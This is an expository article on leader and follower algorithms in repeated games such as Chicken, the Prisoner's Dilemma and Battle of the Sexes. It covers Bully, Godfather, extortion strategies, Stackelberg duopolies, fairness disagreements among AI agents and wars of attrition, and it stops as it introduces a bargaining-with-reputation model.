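# When two leader algorithms meet in repeated games, and when leading pays better than following

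## What does it mean for an algorithm to lead or to follow?

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each can base its next move on what has happened so far. Economists and computer scientists use repeated games to model recurring interactions, such as rival sellers setting prices every day or firms competing in one auction after another. Many algorithms that play these games are either followers or leaders. A follower adapts to what the other player does, as if its own play did not influence the other. A leader chooses its play assuming that the other player will adapt to it. Leaders often earn a lot when they play against followers. But when two leaders hold out for incompatible outcomes, neither adapts, and both can earn very little while the conflict lasts.

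Littman and Stone (2002), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, set out the two roles with radio spectrum auctions in mind. US rules treat open talk between bidders as collusion, so bidders threaten each other through their bids. In an example from Stone and Littman's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, bidder A is winning licence 37 at $1 million and competing with bidder B for licence 63. B then bids $1.1 million on licence 37 and, at the same time, $13,000,037 on licence 63. B uses the last digits of the larger bid to link the two licences and threaten to keep making 37 expensive if A stays in the contest for 63. B is leading here, and the threat works only if A notices it and adapts.

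### Payoffs, best responses and security levels

In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, in every round. Each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table gives the payoff to each. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) describes a common setting in which both players know the table, see both actions after every round, and try to maximize their own average payoff per round. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history of play, and it may include some randomness.

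A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a given strategy of the other player. If each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A player must know the other's strategy to work out a best response. Without that knowledge, it can still get its security level, which is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does.

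Three stage games supply most of the examples in this field. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Yield | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Insist** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

| Battle of the Sexes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
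| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and earn 1 each, which is also the security level. They would earn 3 each if they both cooperated.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The stage game therefore has two equilibria in which one player insists and the other yields, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields. Yielding guarantees a player at least 1.5, the security level. If both insist, they get 1 each, the worst payoff in the table.

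*Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following* (Knobbout and Vreeswijk, 2011) uses a version of Battle of the Sexes in which both players want to make the same choice, but the row player prefers A and the column player prefers B. The row player gets 3 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, and both players get 0 if their choices differ. The row player can guarantee an average of 0.75 per round by choosing A with probability ¼, which earns 3 × ¼ if the other player chooses A and 1 × ¾ if the other player chooses B.

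To compare strategies, researchers often run a round-robin tournament. The political scientist Robert Axelrod organised two for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs above. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that every entry met every other entry, a copy of itself and a player that cooperated at random half the time, and that Axelrod ranked the entries by their average payoff over all matches. Tit for Tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action, won both tournaments. An entry's average payoff depends on which other strategies enter. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times, Tit for Tat came first in about 63 percent of the runs, and they found it hard to dislodge as long as the original entries made up most of the field. Whether leading pays depends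 just as much on the population mix, meaning the shares of leaders, followers and other types among the opponents.

### Q-learning, an algorithm that follows

Littman and Stone's followers run Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, $Q(x,i)$, for each state $x$ and action $i$. The number estimates the total payoff, with later rounds counting for less, from taking action $i$ in state $x$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each round the learner moves one entry part of the way toward what it has just observed:

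$$Q(x,i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,i) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{i'} Q(y,i')\right)$$

Here $r$ is the payoff just received and $y$ is the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and the discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much future payoffs count. In most rounds the learner takes the action with the highest entry. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random instead, so that it keeps trying the alternatives.

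This procedure finds a best response to an opponent that never changes. The states in its table determine what it can learn about an opponent that reacts. Littman and Stone use two versions. Q0 has a single state, so it has no memory of past play. Q1's state is its own previous action, so it can learn that its current payoff depends on what it did one round ago.

### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone pair these learners with two leaders. Bully always plays the one action that pays it most if the other player best-responds. Write $M_1$ for the leader's payoffs and $M_2$ for the follower's, with $i$ the leader's action and $j$ the follower's. Bully plays

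$$i^* = \arg\max_i M_1(i, j^*_i), \qquad \text{where } j^*_i = \arg\max_j M_2(i,j).$$

In Chicken, if the leader yields, the follower's best response is to insist (3.5 beats 3), and the leader gets 1.5. If the leader insists, the follower's best response is to yield (1.5 beats 1), and the leader gets 3.5. Bully therefore insists in every round. By the same calculation, Bully always plays its own favourite in Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower defects whatever the leader does, so Bully defects because it would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

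Economists call Bully a Stackelberg leader, after the model of a market in which one firm moves first. Powers and colleagues use a small game to show why such a leader may pick an action that looks like a mistake. The row player gets 2 or 4 from playing Down and 1 or 3 from playing Up, depending on the column player's choice, so Down is better by one point in either case. But a column player that learns to best-respond will answer Down with the column that gives the row player 2, and Up with the column that gives it 3. Bully therefore plays Up, because the change in the column player's behaviour gains it more than the one point it gives up each round.

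Godfather uses the threat of punishment to steer the other player toward a target outcome, a pair of actions chosen to give both players more than their security levels. It plays its part of the pair in the first round and after any round in which the other player did its part. After any other round, it punishes the other player by playing whatever holds that player down to its security level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with mutual cooperation as the target, this strategy is Tit for Tat.

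In Chicken, both yielding is the only pair of actions that qualifies, because a player who yields to an insister gets only 1.5. Godfather starts by yielding, then insists in the round after its opponent insists. An opponent that always yields gets 3 a round. One that insists once and then yields gets 3.5 followed by 1.5, an average of 2.5, and one that never stops insisting drops to 1. Punishing the opponent also lowers Godfather's own payoff to 1 in every round in which both insist. Godfather aims for 3 each, whereas Bully aims for 3.5 for itself and leaves the follower 1.5.

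### What leaders earn from learners

Littman and Stone ran each pairing for 30,000 rounds, counted only the last 5,000, and repeated the whole run 100 times. The learners used $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Besides Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, they tried two easier games. In Deadlock, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In Assurance, matching the other player matters most, and the payoff is 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The table gives the average payoff of each column's strategy against each row's learner.

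| Game | Learner faced | Q0 | Q1 | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Q0 | 2.804 | 2.805 | 2.950 | 2.808 |
| Deadlock | Q1 | 2.805 | 2.803 | 2.950 | 2.805 |
| Assurance | Q0 | 1.431 | 1.537 | 2.850 | 1.387 |
| Assurance | Q1 | 1.927 | 1.662 | 2.850 | 2.805 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Q0 | 1.179 | 1.156 | 1.202 | 1.383 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Q1 | 1.169 | 1.204 | 1.198 | 2.947 |
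| Chicken | Q0 | 2.452 | 2.535 | 3.375 | 2.849 |
| Chicken | Q1 | 2.391 | 2.868 | 3.374 | 2.948 |

Bully's score in Chicken is as high as it could be against learners that pick at random in one round out of ten. Such a learner insists by accident in one round out of twenty, so Bully can average at most 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. Bully's score therefore shows that the learners insisted only by accident. The name "Bully" is a little misleading, since the same formula makes the algorithm cooperate in every round of Assurance, which leads the learner to the outcome that is best for both.

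In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader gains nothing by being stubborn, but it can gain a lot by threatening punishment if the learner can connect the punishment with the offence. Q1 can make that connection against Godfather. Ignoring exploration, steady cooperation gives Q1 a discounted total of 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + ... = 30. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation gives it 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 29.3. Q1 learned to cooperate despite this small difference, and Godfather averaged 2.947. Q0 has only one state. Defecting raises its payoff immediately, but the penalty arrives a round later, when Q0 attributes it to whatever action it is taking then. Godfather averaged 1.383 against Q0, with wide variation between runs.

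Two followers without memory (Q0 learners) did poorly in three of the four games. In Assurance they usually matched, but not on the better outcome any more often than the worse one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on defection. In Chicken they fell at random into one of the two lopsided equilibria and averaged about 2.5. Memory helped in one case that surprised Littman and Stone, where two Q1 learners in Chicken averaged 2.868 with hardly any variation. They mostly yielded to each other, but every few dozen rounds they insisted for a while, until their payoffs fell and they went back to yielding.

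More recent work suggests that the poor result for followers in the Prisoner's Dilemma also depends on what the learners remember. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, gave each of two Q-learners a memory of both players' last actions, kept them exploring at a constant rate, and ran them for 200 million rounds under 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings. Over a good part of that range, the pair spent most of its time in cooperative strategies, including win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which both players did the same thing and defects after a mismatch. For cooperation to prevail, the reward for it had to be larger when mutual defection had a higher payoff or the learners explored more often. These runs were several thousand times longer than Littman and Stone's, so they don't show that two followers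 would learn to cooperate in a reasonable time.

The 2002 tables make a strong case for leading, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Littman and Stone tested the learners at only one setting, and both leaders need the other player's payoffs to choose their play. The scores cover only the last 5,000 rounds, so they leave out whatever the leader lost while the learner was still adapting. Most important for what follows, Littman and Stone published scores for leaders and followers only against followers, never for one leader against another. They noted in their conclusion that two Bullies playing Chicken would each hold out against the other.

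### How far a follower can be led

Theory supports the finding that a simple, steady leader can move a wide range of learners. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews algorithms whose regret vanishes over time. Regret is the per-round gap between the learner's payoff and what the best single action would have earned if played throughout. A leader that plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round gives such a learner an unchanging environment, so the learner converges to a best response, as the leader's strategy assumes. Knobbout and Vreeswijk prove a similar result for Bully, which works against any opponent that learns to best-respond to a constant action. This class is very large because few things are easier to learn than a constant action.

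Some followers let the leader get more than the Stackelberg payoff. Many common no-regret algorithms choose actions by their cumulative past payoffs, and a leader can exploit this by changing its play halfway through, when the totals still reflect what it did earlier. Hartline gives an example of a game in which no fixed commitment, even a randomised one, gets the leader more than 0 a round, but playing one action for the first half of the match and another for the second half averages about 1. Learners that meet a stricter standard, known as no swap regret, judge each action only by the rounds in which they played it, and no leader can get more than the Stackelberg payoff against them in the long run.

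Leading can also fail because of the game itself. Knobbout and Vreeswijk describe a "non-teaching game" in which the row player earns 1 for matching the column player's choice and 0 otherwise, while the column player always earns 0. The row player has nothing to promise or threaten, because the column player is indifferent between all the outcomes. The column player could perhaps lead, but it has no reason to. The row player can sensibly only randomise evenly, which secures 0.5 on average, and then follow if the column player favours one action.

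The same two authors doubt that there is a sharp line between leading and following. Godfather is classed as a leader, even though it responds to the other player's last action, as a follower might. A Q-learner is usually considered a follower, but with a low learning rate it keeps to one course of play for a long time, which looks like leading to its opponent. With a high learning rate, the same algorithm adapts quickly. Some programs also switch roles during a match. It seems best to treat "leader" and "follower" as descriptions of how an algorithm behaves toward a particular opponent over a particular stretch of play. This makes it hard for a leader to decide when to stop teaching. Knobbout and Vreeswijk note that if their own algorithm stops too early, it may abandon a slow learner that was about to start following. Waiting longer avoids that mistake, but an opponent that hasn't changed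 its play yet may be another leader.

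## What happens when two leaders meet?

Two leaders can do very well against each other if their target outcomes are compatible, meaning that a single course of play satisfies both, so neither has to adapt. If the targets are incompatible, the leaders clash, which means that for a stretch of play both hold out and both earn little. Littman and Stone warned that their leaders could do badly against each other because they "assume that their opponents can adapt to their strategies". Knobbout and Vreeswijk attributed the problem to agents trying to teach different outcomes of the same game.

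### Bully and Godfather in every combination

Both algorithms are simple enough that we can work out their matches by hand. In Chicken, two Bullies insist in every round and get 1 each, although either could guarantee itself 1.5 by yielding. Two Godfathers start by yielding, and since each sees the other yield, both keep yielding and get 3 each.

When Bully meets Godfather, Bully gets 3.5 in the first round and Godfather gets 1.5. Godfather then punishes Bully by insisting. Bully always insists, so every later round is identical to one between two Bullies, and both get 1.

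The table gives the average payoffs in a long match, with the first-named player's payoff on the left. In the Battle of the Sexes rows, the first-named player prefers A.

| Game | Security level | Bully, Bully | Godfather, Godfather | Bully, Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
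| Battle of the Sexes, both target A | 0.75 | cannot occur | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Battle of the Sexes, each targets its favourite | 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.25 |

Two Bullies get the best outcome in Assurance because each cooperates on the assumption that the other will too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both target mutual defection. Their targets are compatible, so they reach that outcome, but each earns less than it would if both cooperated.

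In Battle of the Sexes, one Bully always plays A and the other always plays B, so both get 0 in every round. Two outcomes give both players more than their security level of 0.75, and Godfather's definition doesn't specify which one to pick. If both Godfathers pick the same outcome, they play it in every round. If each picks its own favourite, they mismatch in the first round and both start to punish.

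Punishing in this game requires randomising. To hold the column player down to 0.75, the row player chooses A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼. The column player then averages 0.75 from either action, since A gives ¾ × 1 and B gives ¼ × 3. The column player punishes with the odds reversed. A player can therefore average at most 0.75 a round. The actual average is lower because a random draw sometimes produces the action that makes the other Godfather stop punishing. That Godfather then returns to its own favourite, which gives the one still punishing only 0.25 on average. Over a long match, each averages 0.64 a round.

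The two leaders would get 2 each by taking turns. Stone and Littman extended Godfather to such cases by proving that when no single outcome works as a target, players can move between two outcomes in a fixed sequence and use threats to keep each other to it. In symmetric games, the sequence is alternation. But the players still need to agree on whose favourite comes first. If each opens with its own favourite and then alternates, one plays A, B, A, B while the other plays B, A, B, A, and they never match.

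### Two extortioners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Clashes have different causes. In Chicken, each Bully demands 3.5, and the game can't pay that to both. The same kind of excess appears in a family of strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma that state their demand as an equation, which makes it possible to prove what happens when two of them meet. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player X can enforce

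$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P), \qquad \chi > 1,$$

against any opponent Y. Here $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the players' average payoffs and $P$ is the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 in the usual version of the game. The extortion factor $\chi$ sets how unequal the split is. With $\chi = 3$, X's gain over mutual defection is three times Y's.

To enforce the equation, X needs to remember only the last round. Suppose X got $x$ in that round and Y got $y$. X calculates

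$$\phi\,\big[(x - P) - \chi\,(y - P)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a small positive constant. If X defected in the last round, this number is its probability of cooperating now. If X cooperated, the probability is 1 plus this number, which is then negative. In either case, the expression gives the expected change in X's cooperation from one round to the next. Over many rounds these changes add up to the difference between X's final and initial probabilities of cooperating, which can't exceed 1 in size. Their average therefore shrinks toward zero as the match goes on, whatever Y does, and if the bracket averages zero, the equation holds. This short proof comes from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Press and Dyson's original proof used determinants, which is why the literature calls these strategies "zero-determinant".

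In Press and Dyson's example with $\chi = 3$, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating while Y defected, 7/26 after defecting while Y cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Y does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.91 a round and X about 3.73. A follower will accept this because always defecting would earn it only 1 a round.

Now suppose that Y also extorts, with a factor $\chi'$, so that $s_Y - P = \chi'(s_X - P)$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

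$$s_X - P = \chi\chi'\,(s_X - P).$$

Since $\chi\chi'$ is greater than 1, the equation holds only if $s_X = P$, and then $s_Y = P$ as well. Two extortioners, in Hilbe and colleagues' words, "hold each other down to surplus zero", which becomes a handicap once they are common in a population. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so once two of them defect in the same round, they both defect in every later round. Two copies of the example strategy reach mutual defection, on average, about seven rounds after a round of mutual cooperation.

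One extortioner can be enough to leave both players with $P$, as happens when an extortioner meets Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat enforces the same equation with a factor of 1, so the product of the two factors is still above 1. When Tit for Tat meets itself, the product is exactly 1, and the equations require only that the two payoffs be equal, whether high or low.

The result changes completely if both players measure from $R$, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of from $P$:

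$$s_X - R = \chi\,(s_Y - R), \qquad \chi > 1.$$

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such strategies generous because the player using one bears the larger share of any shortfall from $R$. The same substitution shows that two generous players must both get $R$, and mutual cooperation is now the state that neither leaves.

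*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) describes the whole family, in which the baseline can be any value from $P$ to $R$. Two players with the same baseline, and factors above 1, each get exactly that baseline. If their baselines differ, their payoffs are a compromise, found by solving the two equations. For example, when an extortioner with a baseline of 1 meets a generous player with a baseline of 3, and both have a factor of 3, the extortioner averages 2.5 and the generous player 1.5. They avoid the clash because the generous player takes most of the loss. These results are for endless games in which every round counts equally. Dimou and McAvoy prove that if later rounds count for less, players can enforce fewer relations, and Tit for Tat can no longer guarantee equal payoffs.

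Press and Dyson expected a different outcome if both players understood these strategies. A related strategy lets a player fix the other's average payoff anywhere between $P$ and $R$, though not its own. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Press proposed a treaty under which each player sets the other's payoff to $R$. A player who cheated would not raise their own payoff, and the other player could lower it in return. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out in the same discussion that if each player's strategy guarantees it twice the other's payoff, both get nothing. The treaty avoids this because the players agree on a compatible target before either starts enforcing anything.

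Press and Dyson compare the situation where the players have no agreement to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Y can refuse to cooperate in the hope that X will lower its extortion factor. This can work only if X is watching and able to change its strategy. Otherwise, refusing only hurts both players.

### Two firms that both try to lead

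Economists knew about the problem long before they could test it with algorithms. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good at a price of $120 - Q$, where $Q$ is their combined output. If one firm commits to an output $q$, the other's best response is to produce $(120 - q)/2$. The leader's profit is then $q(120 - q)/2$, which is largest at $q = 60$. The follower produces 30, the price is 30, and the leader earns 1,800 while the follower earns 900. If the firms choose simultaneously and each best-responds to the other, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. But if both produce the leader's 60, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

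| | Follow | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow** | 1,600, 1,600 | 900, 1,800 |
| **Lead** | 1,800, 900 | 0, 0 |

The choice of roles is a game of Chicken. Each firm most wants to lead a follower, but would rather follow than face another leader.

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the case with two leaders in 1934 and named it the Bowley duopoly. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, recount his argument that the follower would not accept its smaller profit forever and would eventually try to lead again, restarting the conflict. Later theorists objected that two leaders can't be in equilibrium, because each acts on a false belief about the other. For example, a firm that knew its rival would produce 60 would produce 30 and earn 900.

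Wako and Ohta show that such a clash can last if somebody else gains from it. In their model, a manufacturer sells to two competing retailers. With the demand above and negligible costs, the wholesale price is 60. If one retailer leads and the other follows, they sell 45 units at a price of 75. Two leaders sell 60 units at the wholesale price of 60, so they make no profit, but the manufacturer's revenue rises from 2,700 to 3,600. The manufacturer can then pay each retailer a rebate of 450, as much as a leader would have earned against a follower, and keep 2,700. With one leader, it would keep only 2,475 after raising the follower's profit to 450. Wako and Ohta connect this with Japanese markets for beer and frozen food, where producers have paid rebates to retailers that relentlessly cut prices. The rebates are consistent with the model, though producers might pay them for other reasons.

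If one firm is better placed to lead, the two may avoid conflict. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) analyses a game in which each firm can either commit to an output early or wait. It concludes that only the low-cost firm will commit, because committing is riskier for the firm with higher costs. Identical firms have no cost difference to determine which one leads.

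Human subjects given the chance to lead in laboratory games have mostly not sorted themselves into a leader and a follower. In *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999), the players of a duopoly game could choose their output in either of two periods. A player who chose early didn't know whether the other was doing the same, while a player who waited could see any early choice. Theory predicted that one leader would emerge, but such Stackelberg equilibria were extremely rare. The players often ended up with the outputs of firms that choose simultaneously, and they sometimes colluded.

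### Targets that are fair but different

Two leaders can clash even if neither is greedy. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study agents that aim for a fair outcome but apply different standards of fairness. Their simplest example is an unequal version of Battle of the Sexes, in which the players choose between Bach and Stravinsky.

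| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. A third standard, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two payoffs. The players do best by this standard if they let a coin they can both see decide between the two outcomes. Their average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone. All three standards are impartial, meaning that swapping the players would not change the verdict.

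An impartial standard gives a way to tell an excessive demand from a reasonable one. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game with two equilibria, one paying 15 and 10 and the other paying 1 and 11. The second player would prefer the second equilibrium, but no impartial standard would choose it. When the game is symmetric, impartial standards agree on tossing a fair coin, so none supports a Bully that insists on its own favourite in every round of the original Battle of the Sexes. In the unequal version, both players can make demands that an impartial standard supports and still get 0.

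To test how much this matters, Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play each other, much as two companies might build negotiating systems independently. One of their algorithms works like Godfather, but in more complicated games. It learns to cooperate in a way that maximises a chosen standard of fairness, and punishes any defection it detects. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the unequal games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they used the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they used different ones. Learners that anticipate each other's learning had the same problem.

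The agents knew each other's payoffs, and in the Bach or Stravinsky game neither could gain from a mismatch. The failures in that game must therefore come from the agents' incompatible targets rather than from ignorance or a temptation to cheat.

### Punishment that looks like aggression

Even two leaders with the same target can end up in conflict if one treats the other's punishment as a new offence. Suppose two Godfathers are yielding to each other in Chicken and one insists once by mistake. The other insists in the next round as punishment, just as the first returns to yielding. The first then punishes the other for insisting. They keep taking turns insisting and average 2.5 each instead of 3. A second mistake may return both to yielding, but it may also lead both to insist, after which they get 1 each until another mistake occurs.

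Godfather punishes an action regardless of what provoked it. If each player makes random mistakes with the same small probability in each round, the pair will in the long run spend a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes. Each player then averages 2.25 in both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rarer mistakes keep the pair in each outcome for longer, but they don't improve the average.

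Stastny and colleagues saw a related misreading in a game where neither agent made a mistake in play. Two agents move around a grid and collect coins, some of which require both agents to step on them together. Always collecting these shared coins gives the highest total but favours one agent. A fairer arrangement lets the less favoured agent occasionally take a coin for itself. An agent trained to maximise the total sometimes classified this as defection and punished it, although its partner was following an impartial standard.

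People can misread punishment too. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had participants drive a simulated car toward a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other side. Participants earned more the faster they crossed. If a participant forced the self-driving car to back off when it had the right of way, the car punished them in the next round by taking the bridge first and crossing slowly. A participant who didn't connect the two rounds could easily have mistaken this for bullying. The car sounded its horn while a participant was bullying it and throughout the punishment round. The researchers found that without the horn, participants didn't understand why the car behaved as it did.

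With the horn, most of those who had bullied the car stopped after a few rounds, while participants facing a car that always gave way kept bullying it much longer. But the observation about the horn was informal, and the experiment didn't separate the horn's effect from that of the punishment. Cooper and colleagues also tried to reduce the car's losses from punishing, by having it use the policy that earned it the most while holding the participant's reward for the round to two cents. Godfather's punishment doesn't take its own payoff into account. When it punishes a Bully in Battle of the Sexes, it gets 0.25 a round and the Bully gets 0.75.

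Stastny and colleagues tried a more direct remedy for misread punishment. They gave each agent a set of acceptable standards and had it check, before punishing, whether the other was simply following a different standard. If so, the agent picked again at random from its own set. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the two sets had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts two standards will end up following the other side's favourite if the other side accepts only that one, so each designer has a reason to build an agent that accepts only the designer's own favourite.

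## How long do two stubborn players hold out, and what does it cost them?

Two Bullies in Chicken insist forever because neither program has a rule for stopping. A leader that can give up chooses in every round of a clash whether to yield or to insist once more in case the other player yields first. Game theorists call this contest a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed the model in 1974, according to *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game*.

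### The price of one more round

This example uses the Chicken payoffs from the first section and assumes that once one player yields, it keeps yielding and the other keeps insisting. While both insist, each gets 1 a round. A player would get 1.5 by yielding, so it gives up 0.5 for each extra round it insists. If the other player yields first, the one still insisting gets 3.5 in every later round instead of 1.5, a gain of 2 a round.

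The value of that gain depends on how much the player cares about later rounds. Suppose each round counts for a fraction $r$, the discount rate, less than the one before it. Then a gain of 2 per round from now on is worth $2/r$ today, or 200 if $r$ is 1 percent.

Now let $p$ be the probability that the other player yields in any given round. Insisting once more costs 0.5 and brings a gain of $2/r$ with probability $p$. If $p$ is high, it pays to wait, and if $p$ is low, it pays to yield at once. The player is indifferent when

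$$p \times \frac{2}{r} = 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.25\,r.$$

In one kind of equilibrium, one player is sure to insist and the other yields immediately, so there is no clash. But two identical players have no basis for deciding which of them should yield. To behave alike, both must randomise, each yielding at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between yielding and holding out. At a discount rate $r$ of 1 percent, each player yields with a probability of 0.25 percent per round. The chance that at least one yields in a given round is about 0.5 percent, so the clash lasts $2/r$, or 200 rounds, on average.

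The players gain nothing by holding out. Each is always indifferent between insisting and yielding, so its expected payoff equals what it would get by yielding in the first round, 1.5 a round. When later rounds count for less, the clash makes up two thirds of the match's total weight, and each player gets 1 a round during it. The remaining third gives 3.5 a round to one player and 1.5 to the other, or 2.5 on average, and ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 2.5 = 1.5. If the players had tossed a coin at the start to decide who would yield, each could have expected 2.5 a round, and if both had yielded, each would have got 3.

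More patience doesn't raise the players' payoffs. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the average clash lasts 2,000 rounds and each player still averages 1.5. The discount rate can also represent the chance that the match ends after any given round. In that case, a rate of 1 percent gives matches that last 100 rounds on average, and two thirds of them end before either player yields.

The figure of 200 rounds depends on the two players being exactly alike. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2021) studies contests in which payoffs fluctuate at random during the conflict and the players get different payoffs from quitting. In these contests, the players don't randomise in any equilibrium, however small the fluctuations and the difference. The calculation is best read as what players lose in a clash when they have no way to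 tell who should give way.

### Patience

If the players differ in patience, the more patient one is more likely to yield first in the equilibrium where both randomise, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. This happens because each player yields at the rate that keeps the other indifferent, so its chance of yielding depends on the other's discount rate. If one player discounts at 1 percent a round and the other at 2 percent, the patient player yields with probability 0.5 percent a round and the impatient one with probability 0.25 percent, so the patient player is twice as likely to yield first.

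In the model that Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2012) present in *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning*, the patient player wins. Players weigh the payoff lost in the clash so far against what winning would bring, a rule of thumb that the researchers used instead of looking for an equilibrium. In their version of Chicken, two players who both drive straight get 0 each. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each round of a clash, a player therefore gives up the 1 it would have got by swerving, and Wunder and colleagues call the running total its regret.

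A player can't recover past losses, but Wunder and colleagues use them to forecast future ones. Someone who comes upon an event of unknown length should guess that it is halfway through, so the best estimate is that a clash will continue for as long as it has already lasted. The regret so far is then an estimate of the losses still to come.

They measure patience by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where a payoff of 4 in every future round is worth $4/(1-\gamma)$. The less patient player, L, gives up when its regret reaches the value it puts on winning, $4/(1-\gamma_L)$. The winner, W, has built up the same regret by then. Their net values at that moment are

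$$\text{W: } \frac{4}{1-\gamma_W} - \frac{4}{1-\gamma_L}, \qquad \text{L: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma_L} - \frac{4}{1-\gamma_L} = -\frac{3}{1-\gamma_L}.$$

If $\gamma_W$ is 0.99 and $\gamma_L$ is 0.9, the winner nets 360 and the loser −30. If the loser is more patient, with $\gamma_L$ at 0.98, both players do worse, and the winner nets 200 and the loser −150. A player who knew from the start that it was the less patient one should swerve immediately, which in the first case would earn it 10 instead of −30. The clash happens because neither player knows how patient the other is.

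For a player that has to choose during a match, Wunder and colleagues give a more detailed rule. Let $R_s$ be the regret built up in the present standoff, $\hat U_s$ the gain per round that the player expects if the others give way, and $\tau$ the current round. The player switches when

$$R_s \;\ge\; \sum_{t=\tau}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \hat U_s = \frac{\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma}\,\hat U_s.$$

The factor $\gamma^\tau$ shrinks the prize as the standoff continues, so players give up sooner than the net values imply. With a prize of 4 and regret of 1 a round, a player with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives up after 12 rounds instead of 40, and one with $\gamma = 0.98$ after 60 instead of 200.

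When a player gives way, an observer can use the rule to infer limits on its $\gamma$ from how long it waited, and many such observations show how patient a population is. A player does better by claiming the best position and waiting if its opponents are impatient. If they are patient, Wunder and colleagues suggest taking a less attractive position and leaving the others to compete for the best one. Their group's agent, built on a version of this framework, won the 2011 Lemonade Stand tournament.

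They also point out that the dilemma doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player gains nothing in the short term by cooperating first.

### When some players can never yield

So far, each player has known that the other can give up. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses what happens when the other player might be unable to. Two players divide a surplus of 1. Each has a small probability $z$ of being obstinate, meaning it always demands a fixed share $\alpha$ and rejects anything less. Otherwise it is flexible and tries to maximise its discounted payoff. The two demands add up to more than 1, and neither player knows whether the other is obstinate.

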